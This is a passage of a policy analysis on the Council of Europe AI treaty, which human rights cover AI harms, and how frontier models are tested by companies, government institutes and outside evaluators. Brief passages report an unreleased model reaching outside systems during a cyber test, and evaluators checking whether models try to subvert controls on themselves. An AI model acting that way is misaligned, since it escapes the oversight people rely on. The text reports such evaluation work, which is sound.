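The treaty applies in full to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private activity, which includes most of what AI developers do, a party must "address risks and impacts" in line with the treaty's aim. It can apply the principles and obligations of Chapters II to VI to companies or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies the treaty, and can amend the declaration at any time.

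The drafters say that the duty to address risks from private actors is binding, and that a government cannot meet it merely by acknowledging those risks. But they also say that the duty does not necessarily require legislation and that a government may use voluntary measures. A government might therefore try to comply by pointing to pledges such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which companies set their own risk thresholds, although it would have to explain how those pledges protect human rights.

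Three parties or signatories have made declarations on companies, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* in Overheid.nl, the Dutch government's treaty database. Norway declared in September 2024 that it will apply Chapters II to VI to private actors. Its one-sentence declaration does not name a law that will put this into effect.

In its May 2026 declaration, the EU chose the same option but specified how it will carry it out. It will apply the chapters to private actors that market, supply or use AI systems in the EU by implementing its AI Act, and it adds that other EU laws may contribute. This commitment is easier to check than Norway's, because anyone can compare the Act with the treaty. However, it also makes the EU's performance depend on the Act's categories and exceptions. Because the declaration refers to AI systems in the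 European Union, it arguably does not cover a European company that builds a system solely for export.

Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" in May 2025. Its declaration closely repeats the treaty's wording and lists no specific measures. Ukraine may well adopt good ones, but nobody can tell from the declaration what a company there will have to do.

A company's duties can thus depend on its customer. Once Ukraine has ratified the treaty and it is in force, it will apply in full to a system the company runs for a Ukrainian ministry, but only the unnamed measures will apply if the company sells the system to a Ukrainian bank.

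The other signatories can wait until they ratify to declare their choice. The database shows no declaration from the United States, where many of the leading frontier developers are based. The treaty allows only one kind of reservation, which lets federal states limit their duties in areas that belong to their constituent states or provinces.

### Reporting and oversight

Article 24 requires each party to report to the Conference of the Parties, a body of government representatives, within two years of joining and periodically afterward. The report must describe what the party has done about public authorities and private actors. The requirement at least forces a government that chose "other appropriate measures" to say what they were.

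The Conference can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the treaty and help settle disputes between parties. Its recommendations are not legally binding, and it has no fixed schedule. The treaty does not set up an independent committee to examine the parties' reports, like the Human Rights Committee under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, so governments will review each other's reports. Articles 14 and 15 require domestic remedies and safeguards, but the treaty gives individuals no international complaint procedure.

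National oversight may be more useful. Under Article 26, each party must set up or designate at least one body to oversee compliance, and must ensure that it works independently and impartially and has the necessary powers, expertise and resources. The drafters say this expertise includes knowledge of human rights as well as technical knowledge. A party could give the job to its data protection authority, an equality body or a new AI regulator.

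An AI safety institute could qualify too, if it hired people who know human rights law and had real powers over the systems it examined. It could be part of government, because the drafters accept oversight functions "embedded within particular government bodies" if they keep enough distance from those they oversee. This is a generous reading of independence, and an overseer housed in a ministry that promotes AI will need firm legal protection to criticise the ministry's own projects.

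### Objections to the compromise

Civil society groups took part in the negotiations as observers, and some were unhappy with the result. Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law told Reuters in September 2024 that the negotiators had watered the text down into broad principles with so many caveats that she doubted anyone could enforce them. She also objected to the national security exemption and to the lighter scrutiny of private companies, which she called a double standard.

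The drafters' main defence, made throughout the explanatory report, is that the negotiating states have different legal systems and use AI in very different settings, so a uniform rule would have suited few of them. Where a party chooses not to apply the treaty's principles to companies, the drafters expect its approach "to develop over time". Marija Pejčinović Burić, then Secretary General of the Council of Europe, said the text struck the right balance because governments, experts, industry and civil society had all contributed to it. The legal affairs committee of the organisation's Parliamentary Assembly also welcomed the finished draft in a report by Ævarsdóttir (2024), *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy*.

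The defence answers the charge of vagueness fairly well. A framework convention starts with general principles, and this treaty's preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues. Courts may also make the principles more precise. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, argues that these principles can guide the interpretation and development of human rights standards. For example, a judge deciding whether secret scoring software violates the right to privacy could look at the treaty's transparency requirements.

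Differences between legal systems are a weaker justification for the looser rule on companies. States already have a duty to protect people from abuse by businesses, and these differences explain why they might use different laws to do it, but not why voluntary measures should be enough. The reason is more likely political, since a looser rule makes it easier for countries with little AI regulation to sign. If so, the concession has produced signatures from the United States, Canada and Japan, but none of them has ratified the treaty.

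### Status in December 2026

The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the European Parliament approved EU ratification in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The EU ratified on 15 May, and Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June, according to a notice from the Council of Europe (2026). A copy of the Dutch database from 23 October 2026 still shows 21 signatories and only the EU's ratification, and there is no sign of another since.

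The treaty enters into force only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The EU has ratified it but is not a Council member, so four more ratifications are needed, at least three of them from Council members. Fifteen Council members have signed, including Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. No EU countries have signed individually, so the three will probably have to come from outside the EU. The treaty enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, which begins with the fifth ratification. Even if four more signatories ratified this December, it would not enter into force until 1 April 2027.

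The database shows that the United Kingdom and Norway have signed but not ratified the treaty, and it does not list France. Some websites report otherwise. In an update dated August 2025, *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) reports that the treaty had enough ratifications and would enter into force on 1 November 2025, and it names all three countries among the states that had ratified.

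### From the treaty to a government purchase

Suppose the asylum office of an EU country wants to buy software that translates applicants' statements and flags contradictions in them. Under the treaty, the duty to assess this software would reach the office in several steps.

Article 16 gives the EU, as a party to the treaty, the duty to manage the risks AI systems pose to human rights. Article 3 extends that duty to public authorities, and the explanatory report specifically includes procurement and contracting. A public office buying AI software therefore has to consider rights during the purchase and cannot leave them to the vendor until the software is running.

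However, domestic law has to give the office direct instructions, because the treaty does not. In the EU, this is chiefly the AI Act, which divides the duties between the provider that sells the system and the deployer that uses it. For systems the Act classes as high-risk, the provider must manage and test for risks before sale, and certain deployers, including public bodies, must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use.

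The office can hardly do its part without information from the vendor. If the software makes more mistakes in Tigrinya than in French, it may flag contradictions that a Tigrinya-speaking applicant never made. The office should ask for error rates by language before it signs the contract, while it can still refuse to buy. The contract should also require new tests after significant changes to the software, in line with Article 16.

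The Act's categories can leave gaps in protection. If the vendor sells the translation tool separately, the office may find that the tool is not high-risk and that the Act requires no such assessment. The EU could defend this under the treaty, which allows "graduated and differentiated" measures, but the applicant would still be exposed to the mistranslation.

For now, the treaty adds little to this chain, because the AI Act is EU law whether or not the treaty takes effect. It could change more in a country without a general AI law, such as Switzerland, which has decided to ratify it. *No Swiss AI Act*, by the Swiss law firm Bär & Karrer, explains that the treaty is not self-executing there, meaning that private parties cannot rely on it directly. Switzerland will need new legislation, for example on risk and impact assessments.

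A Swiss federal office buying the same software must already carry out an impact assessment under Article 22 of the data protection act if its data processing poses a high risk to people's personality or fundamental rights, according to the Swiss Federal Administration's workshop papers, *Partizipative Arbeitstagung zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention*. This duty would probably cover the sensitive contents of an asylum file, but it is less clear that the office would have to check whether the software treats speakers of different languages equally.

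The Swiss government is drafting a law to implement the treaty, with rules on risk assessment, non-discrimination and supervision. It plans to consult the public on the draft in spring 2027, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page by OFCOM, the Swiss communications office. Parliament must then pass the law, so Switzerland is unlikely to provide one of the missing ratifications soon.

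## Which rights are covered, and whose

Neither the Council of Europe treaty nor the summit declarations create new human rights, so a government's promise to protect human rights from AI covers only the rights in treaties it has already ratified and in customary international law. Customary law binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

### The same words, different duties

The 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration have not all ratified the same treaties. A United Nations table from July 2024 lists 24 of them as parties to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. A matching table for the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights lists a different set of 24.

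| Bletchley signatories | Civil and political rights | Economic, social and cultural rights |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Party since 1992 | Not a party |
| China | Signed in 1998, not ratified | Party since 2001 |
| Saudi Arabia, Singapore, United Arab Emirates | Not parties | Not parties |
| The other 23 countries | Parties | Parties |

Only Oman joined the United Nations covenant on civil and political rights between October 2024 and August 2026, so the gaps in that column remain.

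The United States and China, home to most of the leading AI developers, have each ratified only one Covenant, and each a different one. An American who loses a disability benefit because of faulty software has no right to social security under the Covenants, although she may have a discrimination claim. In China the position is roughly the reverse, but it also depends on where a person lives. According to the United Nations' *Tables for UN Compilation on China* (2018), the civil and political covenant applies in Hong Kong and Macao even though China has not ratified it. Article 17 on privacy therefore protects people in Hong Kong, but not in neighbouring Shenzhen, if the authorities use AI to scan their private messages.

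Ratification can also be partial. WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, publishes the declarations states have attached to the economic and social covenant. Türkiye, which signed the Bletchley Declaration, reserved the right to interpret part of the article on education according to its own constitution. Kuwait, which did not sign at Bletchley, declared that the right to social security would apply only to Kuwaitis. Germany objected that this would exclude the many foreigners working in Kuwait. If Kuwait automated its benefits decisions, a foreign worker could find that the government did not recognise her right to social security.

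A state's obligations can also change over time. Ukraine told the UN in January 2025 that martial law made it necessary to keep derogating from four provisions of the United Nations covenant, including those on fair trial and privacy. In August 2026, it notified the UN of the latest extension of martial law. "Each state's obligations" therefore covers less in Ukraine during the war than before it.

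Governments looking for rights that nearly all of them have accepted could start with those of children and disabled people. The United Nations' *Treaties Close to Achieving Universal Participation* (2026) lists 196 parties to the Convention on the Rights of the Child and 193 to the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the Seoul ministers cited, also has 193 parties. China is a party to both rights conventions, while the United States has signed but not ratified them.

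Every UN member is also supposed to undergo a periodic review of its human rights record by the other members, whatever treaties it has joined. On 10 November 2026 the United States missed its review for the second time, which Human Rights Watch's *US Failure to Undergo UN Rights Review Should Not be Tolerated* (2026) describes as unprecedented. Washington said that taking part would imply support for the UN Human Rights Council, according to CNA's *US skips UN human rights review, drawing criticism* (2026). The Council postponed the review until January in the hope of persuading the United States to take part. The US absence weakens the argument that AI summits can leave countries' records to the Council.

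### Three lists of rights

A signatory that wants to know which rights AI might affect can consult several lists. The International Bill of Human Rights has the broadest reach. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. The newest is a checklist for people assessing an AI system, COBRA Resources E in the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026). It has seventeen "areas of potential concern", each with examples of AI risks and the treaty articles that may apply. The treaty references apply only to states that have joined the relevant treaty.

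The lists agree on most of the classic freedoms and differ more on the rest:

| Subject | International Bill | EU Charter | COBRA Resources E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | One article in the civil and political covenant | Privacy, plus a separate right to data protection | Own area |
| Discrimination | Both Covenants | A chapter on equality | Own area, with 17 example characteristics |
| Expression | Civil and political covenant | Yes | Own area |
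| Asylum | Universal Declaration only | Yes | No area of its own |
| Work | Economic and social covenant | Several articles | Own area |
| Health and social security | Economic and social covenant | Yes | One shared area |
| Culture and science | Mainly the economic and social covenant | Yes | Own area |
| Environment | No separate right | A duty on EU policy | Own area, cautiously worded |
| Children | Both Covenants | Yes | Own area |
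| Disability | No article of its own | Yes | A ground of discrimination |
| Elections | Civil and political covenant | European Parliament and local elections | Part of the area on democracy |

The gap on asylum matters to the applicant with the mistranslated file, because an assessor going through the seventeen headings would have to think of her case themselves. The assessor could still include it, since the area on justice covers decisions by public bodies, and language and immigration status are both listed as protected characteristics.

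The Council of Europe gives many examples of the environmental harm AI causes, from the energy used in training to pollution from mining rare earths. It is more cautious about whether anyone has a right to be protected from that harm, saying only that "in some jurisdictions" human rights law may recognise some responsibility of public authorities. In the Americas, the Protocol of San Salvador contains a right to a healthy environment, while the Covenants cover it only indirectly, through the right to health.

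AI agreements use a much shorter list than any of these. Privacy and non-discrimination appear most often. Freedom of expression appears less often, although *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* lists all three among the usual subjects of AI regulation.

Economic and social rights appear in these agreements mostly as benefits that AI could bring. In their statement, ministers at the AI Seoul Summit expected AI to strengthen social safety nets, improve health and education, and "reduce the burden on employees". They did not mention that a welfare agency might use AI to stop people's payments, or that an employer might use it to watch staff all day. They encouraged developers to consider their environmental footprint, but did not connect this to anyone's rights. The statement does not name disabled people, though "vulnerable groups" may include them.

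The list is short for practical reasons. Many countries had data protection authorities and discrimination laws before they had AI policies, so officials knew whom to ask. The economic and social covenant also lets states realise many of its rights progressively, which makes a breach harder to identify. That is a poor reason to leave these rights out altogether. As Germany pointed out in an objection to Pakistan that WIPO reproduces, the ban on discrimination in these rights applies immediately. Even while a government is still building a good health service, which may take years, it may not use software that gives one ethnic group worse care.

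### Hard cases

**Mass job loss.** If a translation agency replaces 200 translators with a model and follows the rules on dismissal, it has probably not violated their right to work. Article 6 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights protects the opportunity to earn a living through freely chosen work and requires the state to pursue full employment, but it does not entitle anyone to keep a particular job. The Council of Europe mentions "AI-based job displacement" only at the end of a sentence about monitoring employees.

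Existing rights deal with the consequences of mass unemployment better than with a company's decision to automate. The translators have a right to social security, which the state must provide without discrimination. But the covenant lets states realise this right progressively, which suits slow improvement better than a sudden wave of layoffs, and the United States has not ratified it.

**Data workers.** People who label training material, sometimes by sorting through violent or abusive content, have the same rights as other workers to fair pay, safe conditions and union membership. Their legal position is fairly clear, but an assessor can easily overlook them. An assessment of a hiring tool naturally starts with the job applicants, and the labellers finished their work months earlier, often for a contractor in another country. The checklist covers unfair labour practices "affecting people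 working on AI", and the methodology spans the whole life of a system, so an assessor who follows it has to consider the labellers as well as the applicants.

If a data labeller works in Nairobi for a contractor to an American developer, Kenya, which has ratified both Covenants, has the main duty to protect her. The developer has a responsibility under the UN Guiding Principles, but the United States has no duty under the Covenant that covers her working conditions.

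**People abroad.** A country that imports a model must protect its own residents from it, but may have little influence over the developer and little information about its tests. The country where the developer is based has more power over it, but its duty to people abroad is less certain. *General comment No. 36*, the UN Human Rights Committee's 2018 interpretation of the right to life, says that states must regulate activities in their territory, including those of companies, that have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable impact" on the right to life of people abroad.

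This goes further than the usual test. According to Northeastern University's *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance on Right to Life* (2018), jurisdiction normally depends on a state's power over a person, but the Committee considers the state's power over the person's enjoyment of the right. The United States has long maintained that the Covenant covers only people who are both in its territory and under its jurisdiction. Even on the Committee's reading, the rule concerns threats to life, so a Nigerian woman who loses a loan because of an American credit model would need a different legal argument.

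**Future people.** The UN Human Rights Committee says that climate change and environmental damage threaten the ability of "present and future generations" to enjoy the right to life. It does not say the same about technology in general, and elsewhere it describes the right as belonging to individuals. Nobody can yet bring a complaint on behalf of someone who has not been born. Supporters of AI safety may not need to settle whether future people hold the right, because a catastrophe in the next few decades would kill people alive now.

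**Elections.** Suppose fake videos made with AI mislead a small share of voters in a close election. Each voter still cast a ballot, and none can show that the videos changed the result. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right to vote in genuine elections and the right to form opinions, but a claim based on one voter's experience would look weak. China, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have not ratified the covenant. The checklist treats democracy as a separate area, so an assessor can record the harm without identifying a victim, but the assessor still can't give anyone a remedy.

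### Preventing catastrophe as a human rights duty

The right to life connects human rights law fairly directly to the severe risks that safety agreements cover. Article 6 of the civil and political covenant requires the law to protect life. The UN Human Rights Committee reads this as a duty to act against all reasonably foreseeable threats, including those from private companies, and says a state can breach this duty even if nobody dies. States must also keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state groups, and should prepare, where necessary, for massive cyberattacks that disrupt essential services.

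The Committee does not discuss general-purpose AI, but its reasoning applies to it too. If a government has good evidence that a model would substantially help someone make a pathogen, it knows about a threat to life and must take reasonable steps, such as requiring safeguards before release. A government whose own institute found the danger in testing can hardly argue later that it was unforeseeable.

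This argument is strong for weapons and cyberattacks, because governments already accept that these threaten life. It is harder to apply to an AI system escaping human control and causing human extinction, since experts disagree about how likely this is. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* tries to address this uncertainty with the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone protection against serious or irreversible harm. The paper argues that precaution is a general principle of international law and that the right to life, interpreted in light of it, obliges states to regulate AI that might cause extinction.

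How much regulation follows depends on which version of the principle one accepts. The strong version would require developers to show that a model is safe before putting it on the market, because they know most about it. A weaker version allows governments to act without waiting for proof. The weaker version has good support. In a dispute over asbestos, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body accepted that a state may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists when it sets health policy.

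Supporters favor the argument partly because human rights law already has courts and committees. A campaigner who relied on precaution alone might struggle to find an international tribunal with jurisdiction over AI. Climate campaigners have taken precautionary arguments to human rights courts for a similar reason.

The Committee treated the risk of technological catastrophe as a human rights matter long before modern AI. In a 1984 comment, reproduced by LCNP, an American group of lawyers opposed to nuclear weapons, it called the design, testing and possession of nuclear weapons one of the greatest threats to the right to life. But nuclear-armed states kept their weapons, which suggests that winning the legal argument may change little.

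### Objections to the right-to-life argument

The main dispute is over what counts as "reasonably foreseeable". In *Osman v. United Kingdom*, a 1998 judgment that the UN Human Rights Committee cites, the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the authorities knew, or should have known, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person. Extinction by a future AI system does not fit that description. The Committee takes a broader view and also expects states to deal with general dangers, such as industrial accidents and disease, where nobody knows in advance who will die. This makes it easier to argue that extinction risk from AI is covered, but loss of control over advanced AI, unlike accidents and disease, has no record of past deaths.

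Critics also object to the burden of regulation. The legal scholar John McGinnis, whom *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* quotes at length, argues that AI's benefits are certain while its existential risks are not, so regulation aimed at those risks should wait until regulators know more. The Committee's statement that protective measures must not place "disproportionate burdens" on states gives him some support. The right to life can even count against delaying AI, which may help to detect outbreaks or treat disease.

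*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* replies that precaution requires measures to be cost-effective, meaning that they achieve enough safety at the lowest cost, but does not require every measure to pass a cost-benefit test. It adds that Cass Sunstein, whose book *Laws of Fear* is a standard source for critics of precaution, accepts a large margin of safety when a risk is catastrophic and nobody can put a probability on it. This is a good reply to anyone who wants no regulation at all, but it gives a government much less help in choosing between, say, compulsory testing and a ban on training larger models.

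The status of precaution is also uncertain. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), the International Court of Justice said that a precautionary approach may be relevant to interpreting a treaty but does not reverse the burden of proof. The Committee asks states to pay "due regard" to precaution in its paragraph on the environment. Extending this to AI by analogy is reasonable, but a government could refuse without contradicting anything the Committee has said.

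China has not ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, so the treaty argument does not cover its developers outside Hong Kong and Macao. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* answers that the right to life is also customary law. That is convincing for the ban on arbitrary killing, but it is much less clear that customary law includes a detailed duty to regulate private companies because of an uncertain future risk.

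Finally, the argument could make the human rights commitment too easy to meet. A government might test whether models give help with pathogens, say it has protected the right to life, and do nothing about discrimination or privacy. Safety measures can also restrict rights. Scanning every user's conversations for signs of weapons research interferes with privacy, and the state would have to justify it under the limitation test.

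The right to life also covers risks to a single person. The UN Human Rights Committee says that asylum seekers who claim a real risk to their lives in their home country must have access to a procedure that could protect them from being sent back. If translation software omits a death threat from an applicant's statement, her right to life is also at stake, but the error would fall below any threshold for catastrophic risk.

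## How frontier models are tested, and where rights enter the tests

If translation software omits a death threat from an asylum applicant's statement, the fault is best found before anyone relies on the software. The summits left that kind of testing to the companies that build the models and to a handful of government institutes, which do a lot of testing, but mostly for other dangers.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

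Companies' main promise to test their models is in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024. AGORA's database entry *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text. Under the commitments, a company first assesses its model's risks before release and, where appropriate, during training. It considers what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work. It then sets risk thresholds and explains how it will stay below them. It also says what it will do if a model crosses one, which in the extreme case means abandoning the model.

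The commitments do not mention human rights. The best basis for bringing them in is a sentence in commitment II, which says that thresholds should "align with relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party". A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters.

If "relevant" agreements include human rights treaties, what a company must consider under the clause depends on which treaties its home country has ratified. Cohere in Canada and Mistral AI in France would have to consider both Covenants. OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States would have to consider only the one on civil and political rights, and Zhipu.ai in China only the one on economic, social and cultural rights. G42 in the United Arab Emirates would have to consider neither, although it could still consider the conventions on the rights of children and disabled people.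 Two companies could therefore sell similar models to the same government ministry but have to apply different thresholds for the same citizens.

A company could also argue that only weapons treaties are relevant. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a press release from the end of the Seoul summit, names the chemical and biological weapons conventions as examples of relevant international law. But the ministers' own statement listed human rights law in the same passage, so a broader reading that includes human rights is plausible.

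No human rights treaty contains a threshold for AI models, so a company would have to derive one. Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, for example, bans arbitrary interference with privacy. A capability threshold would work badly here, because almost any model that can read text can read intercepted messages. But the commitments also let companies define thresholds by "deployment contexts". An American developer could declare that its model must never help a security service search a whole city's private messages without a court's permission. The developer would then check contracts and usage records, rather than test scores, to find out whether a customer had crossed that threshold.

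No company appears to have used the clause this way. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists its influences as technical risk management standards, frontier safety laws, industry practice and a proposal by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines one of its weapons thresholds by comparison with the consequences of COVID-19. Neither document cites a human rights treaty to explain its thresholds. The word "should" makes the clause easy to ignore, and nobody is responsible for checking whether companies follow it.

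Signatories had until the Paris summit of February 2025 to publish a framework, but some had still not done so ten months later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with a framework at that point, when twenty had signed the commitments. Six of the original sixteen signatories were missing from METR's list: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.

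### The dangers on the companies' lists

The table below is based on the 2026 documents for Anthropic and OpenAI, and on METR's December 2025 comparison for the other ten companies. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Company | Risk domains | Rights harms named |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | None |
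| OpenAI | Cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Election interference, under manipulation |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment | None |
| Microsoft | CBRN; cyber; advanced autonomy | None |
| Amazon | CBRN; cyber; automated AI research | None |
| Meta | Cyber; chemical and biological | None |
| xAI | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber; loss of control | None |
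| Magic | Cyber; automated AI research; autonomous replication; biological weapons | None |
| Naver | Loss of control; misuse, such as biochemical weapons | None |
| G42 | Biological; cyber | None |
| Cohere | Malicious use; harmful outputs | Illegal discrimination; child sexual exploitation |
| NVIDIA | Cyber; CBRN; persuasion and manipulation; discrimination | Unlawful discrimination at scale |

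None of the twelve lists surveillance or political repression as a risk domain. Only Cohere and NVIDIA list discrimination, and according to METR their frameworks are among the three that have no capability thresholds. METR also finds that Cohere's framework has no conditions for halting development or deployment, and that NVIDIA's has conditions for halting development only. So even the companies that look for discrimination have not clearly said what finding would keep a model off the market.

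The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own policy on severe risks, tracked persuasion as one of four dangers. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped persuasion and focused on biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. Manipulation reappeared in the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. Those requirements seem to have led OpenAI to restore a danger to elections that it had removed.

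Testing for manipulation is still limited, though. OpenAI has measurable tiers for cyber offence, from giving help that anyone could find online to attacking well-defended targets without human help. It has no tiers for manipulation and calls its approach "exploratory". It argues that monitoring after release deals with influence campaigns better than testing before release. That may be true of a campaign that runs for months, but monitoring only starts once voters are exposed.

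Anthropic, by contrast, limits its policy to catastrophic risks. It leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts, and the findings of that research do not count towards the policy's thresholds. The policy has also become less firm about catastrophic risks. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to keeping its own models' risks at acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. The current version sets out recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

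Thresholds can still change what a company does. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. Within two weeks, OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, and begun rewriting its safety framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased model had reached outside systems during an internal cyber test. None of the twelve frameworks has a capability threshold for discrimination, so evidence that a model discriminates is unlikely to prompt a similar response.

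### Government institutes and their joint tests

Governments wanted a check on the companies' own testing. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), leaders of ten countries and the EU planned to share information about models, create evaluations and data sets together, and build an international network. The statement mentions monitoring "AI harms" but does not mention human rights. An institute could choose to count a wrongly refused asylum claim as one of those harms.

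The first big tests followed the companies' priorities. The American and British AI safety institutes (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) each ran their own tests on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. The tests covered biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and whether the model's safeguards held.

The network's joint exercises came closer to human rights, mostly through their testing of languages. In the first, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tried out shared methods on Meta's Llama 3.1. They tested its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to invent facts not found in a text it was given.

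Singapore led the second exercise, with participants from eight other members, including Japan, Kenya and the EU. They tested two openly available models with more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered violent crime, other crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to bypass the models' safeguards. Human reviewers and another AI model both graded the answers. Safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and the AI grader was more reliable in some languages than in others.

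A third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions. One part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, again in several languages, and the other covered cyberattacks.

Privacy is a human right, and a safeguard that works in English but fails in Telugu raises a question of equal treatment. The institutes did not present either as a human rights test, but their results would be useful for running one. The results would not help the asylum applicant much. If she speaks Tigrinya, her language was not among the ten tested. If she speaks Farsi, the second exercise checked whether a model would refuse a dangerous request in that language, which is little evidence of whether it can translate her account accurately.

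Since then the institutes have moved further from such questions. When Britain launched its institute in 2023, ministers wanted it to explore all the risks of AI, from social harms such as bias to loss of human control. In February 2025 they renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Four months later the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons as its main examples of the risks it would study. The network, like the two institutes, dropped "safety" from its name when it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025.

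British ministers' decision to direct the institute's testers away from bias has some justification, because the country already has an equality commission and a data protection regulator, and an institute with a few hundred staff can't do everything. But unlike those two bodies, the institute routinely sees frontier models before release, so its testers may be the only public officials who could notice early that a model treats some groups worse.

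The US center has meanwhile tested models on a subject closely related to free expression. In September 2025 it reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did. Whatever the motive, the evaluation showed that a government institute can test how a model handles political information when its government wants it to.

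### Fundamental rights in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU goes further than the Seoul commitments, at least on paper. Its AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess "systemic risks", which it defines to include effects on fundamental rights. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet this duty. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

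Under the safety chapter, a company must always assess four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. It must also consider five broad types of risk to work out whether its model poses any other systemic risks. One of the five is risks to fundamental rights, and the others are risks to public health, safety, public security and society as a whole. The Code's examples include risks to privacy, non-discrimination and freedom of expression.

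Every signatory to the Code has to consider fundamental rights, but none has to conclude that its model endangers them. If a developer lists discrimination as a possible risk, it then asks whether that risk is systemic. Under the Act, a systemic risk must, among other things, be specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models. Discrimination fits that condition poorly because much weaker models discriminate too. A developer that follows the process properly can therefore drop discrimination from its list and still comply with the Code.

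The first draft, in November 2024, was stronger. It included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that signatories would have to address. By the third draft, in March 2025, the drafters had moved it to a list of additional risks for companies to consider.

The method of judging risks also suits weapons better than rights. METR quotes the Code's requirement that companies define risk tiers by model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model "has not" reached. This makes sense for building a pathogen, an ability that a model can lack at first and gain later. It fits discrimination less well, because models have had that tendency from the start. The Code does allow companies to add tendencies to the tiers and, for risks outside the four, to use other criteria where tiers do not fit. A company could therefore set a limit on discrimination, but it would have to design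 that limit itself.

OpenAI's public summary of its framework under the Code, for example, lists only the four compulsory risks. Its definition of severe harm includes incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage or losses. OpenAI consulted academics, independent experts, industry bodies and governments in identifying its risks, and it lists the European Commission among those whose feedback it draws on. The Commission is therefore well placed to tell companies if it wants them to take the fifth of the Code that concerns rights more seriously.

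### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Anthropic and OpenAI have since given outside evaluators much more access. None of the published scopes for METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire or Transluce includes discrimination, privacy or surveillance.

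A METR team has had access similar to an employee's at Anthropic since October, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It wants evaluators who are independent and have expertise in assessing what frontier models can do, including how such tests go wrong. A human rights organisation would easily meet the requirement for independence but would struggle to meet the one for expertise.

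METR first used the new access to assess how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had narrower access for an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal report on whether its models might act against people's intentions.

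OpenAI's four evaluators all work on alignment, meaning whether models do what their developers intend, and on related safeguards:

- **Apollo Research** has six people inside the company for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that they will look for signs that models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors.
- **METR** will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
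- **Goodfire** will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
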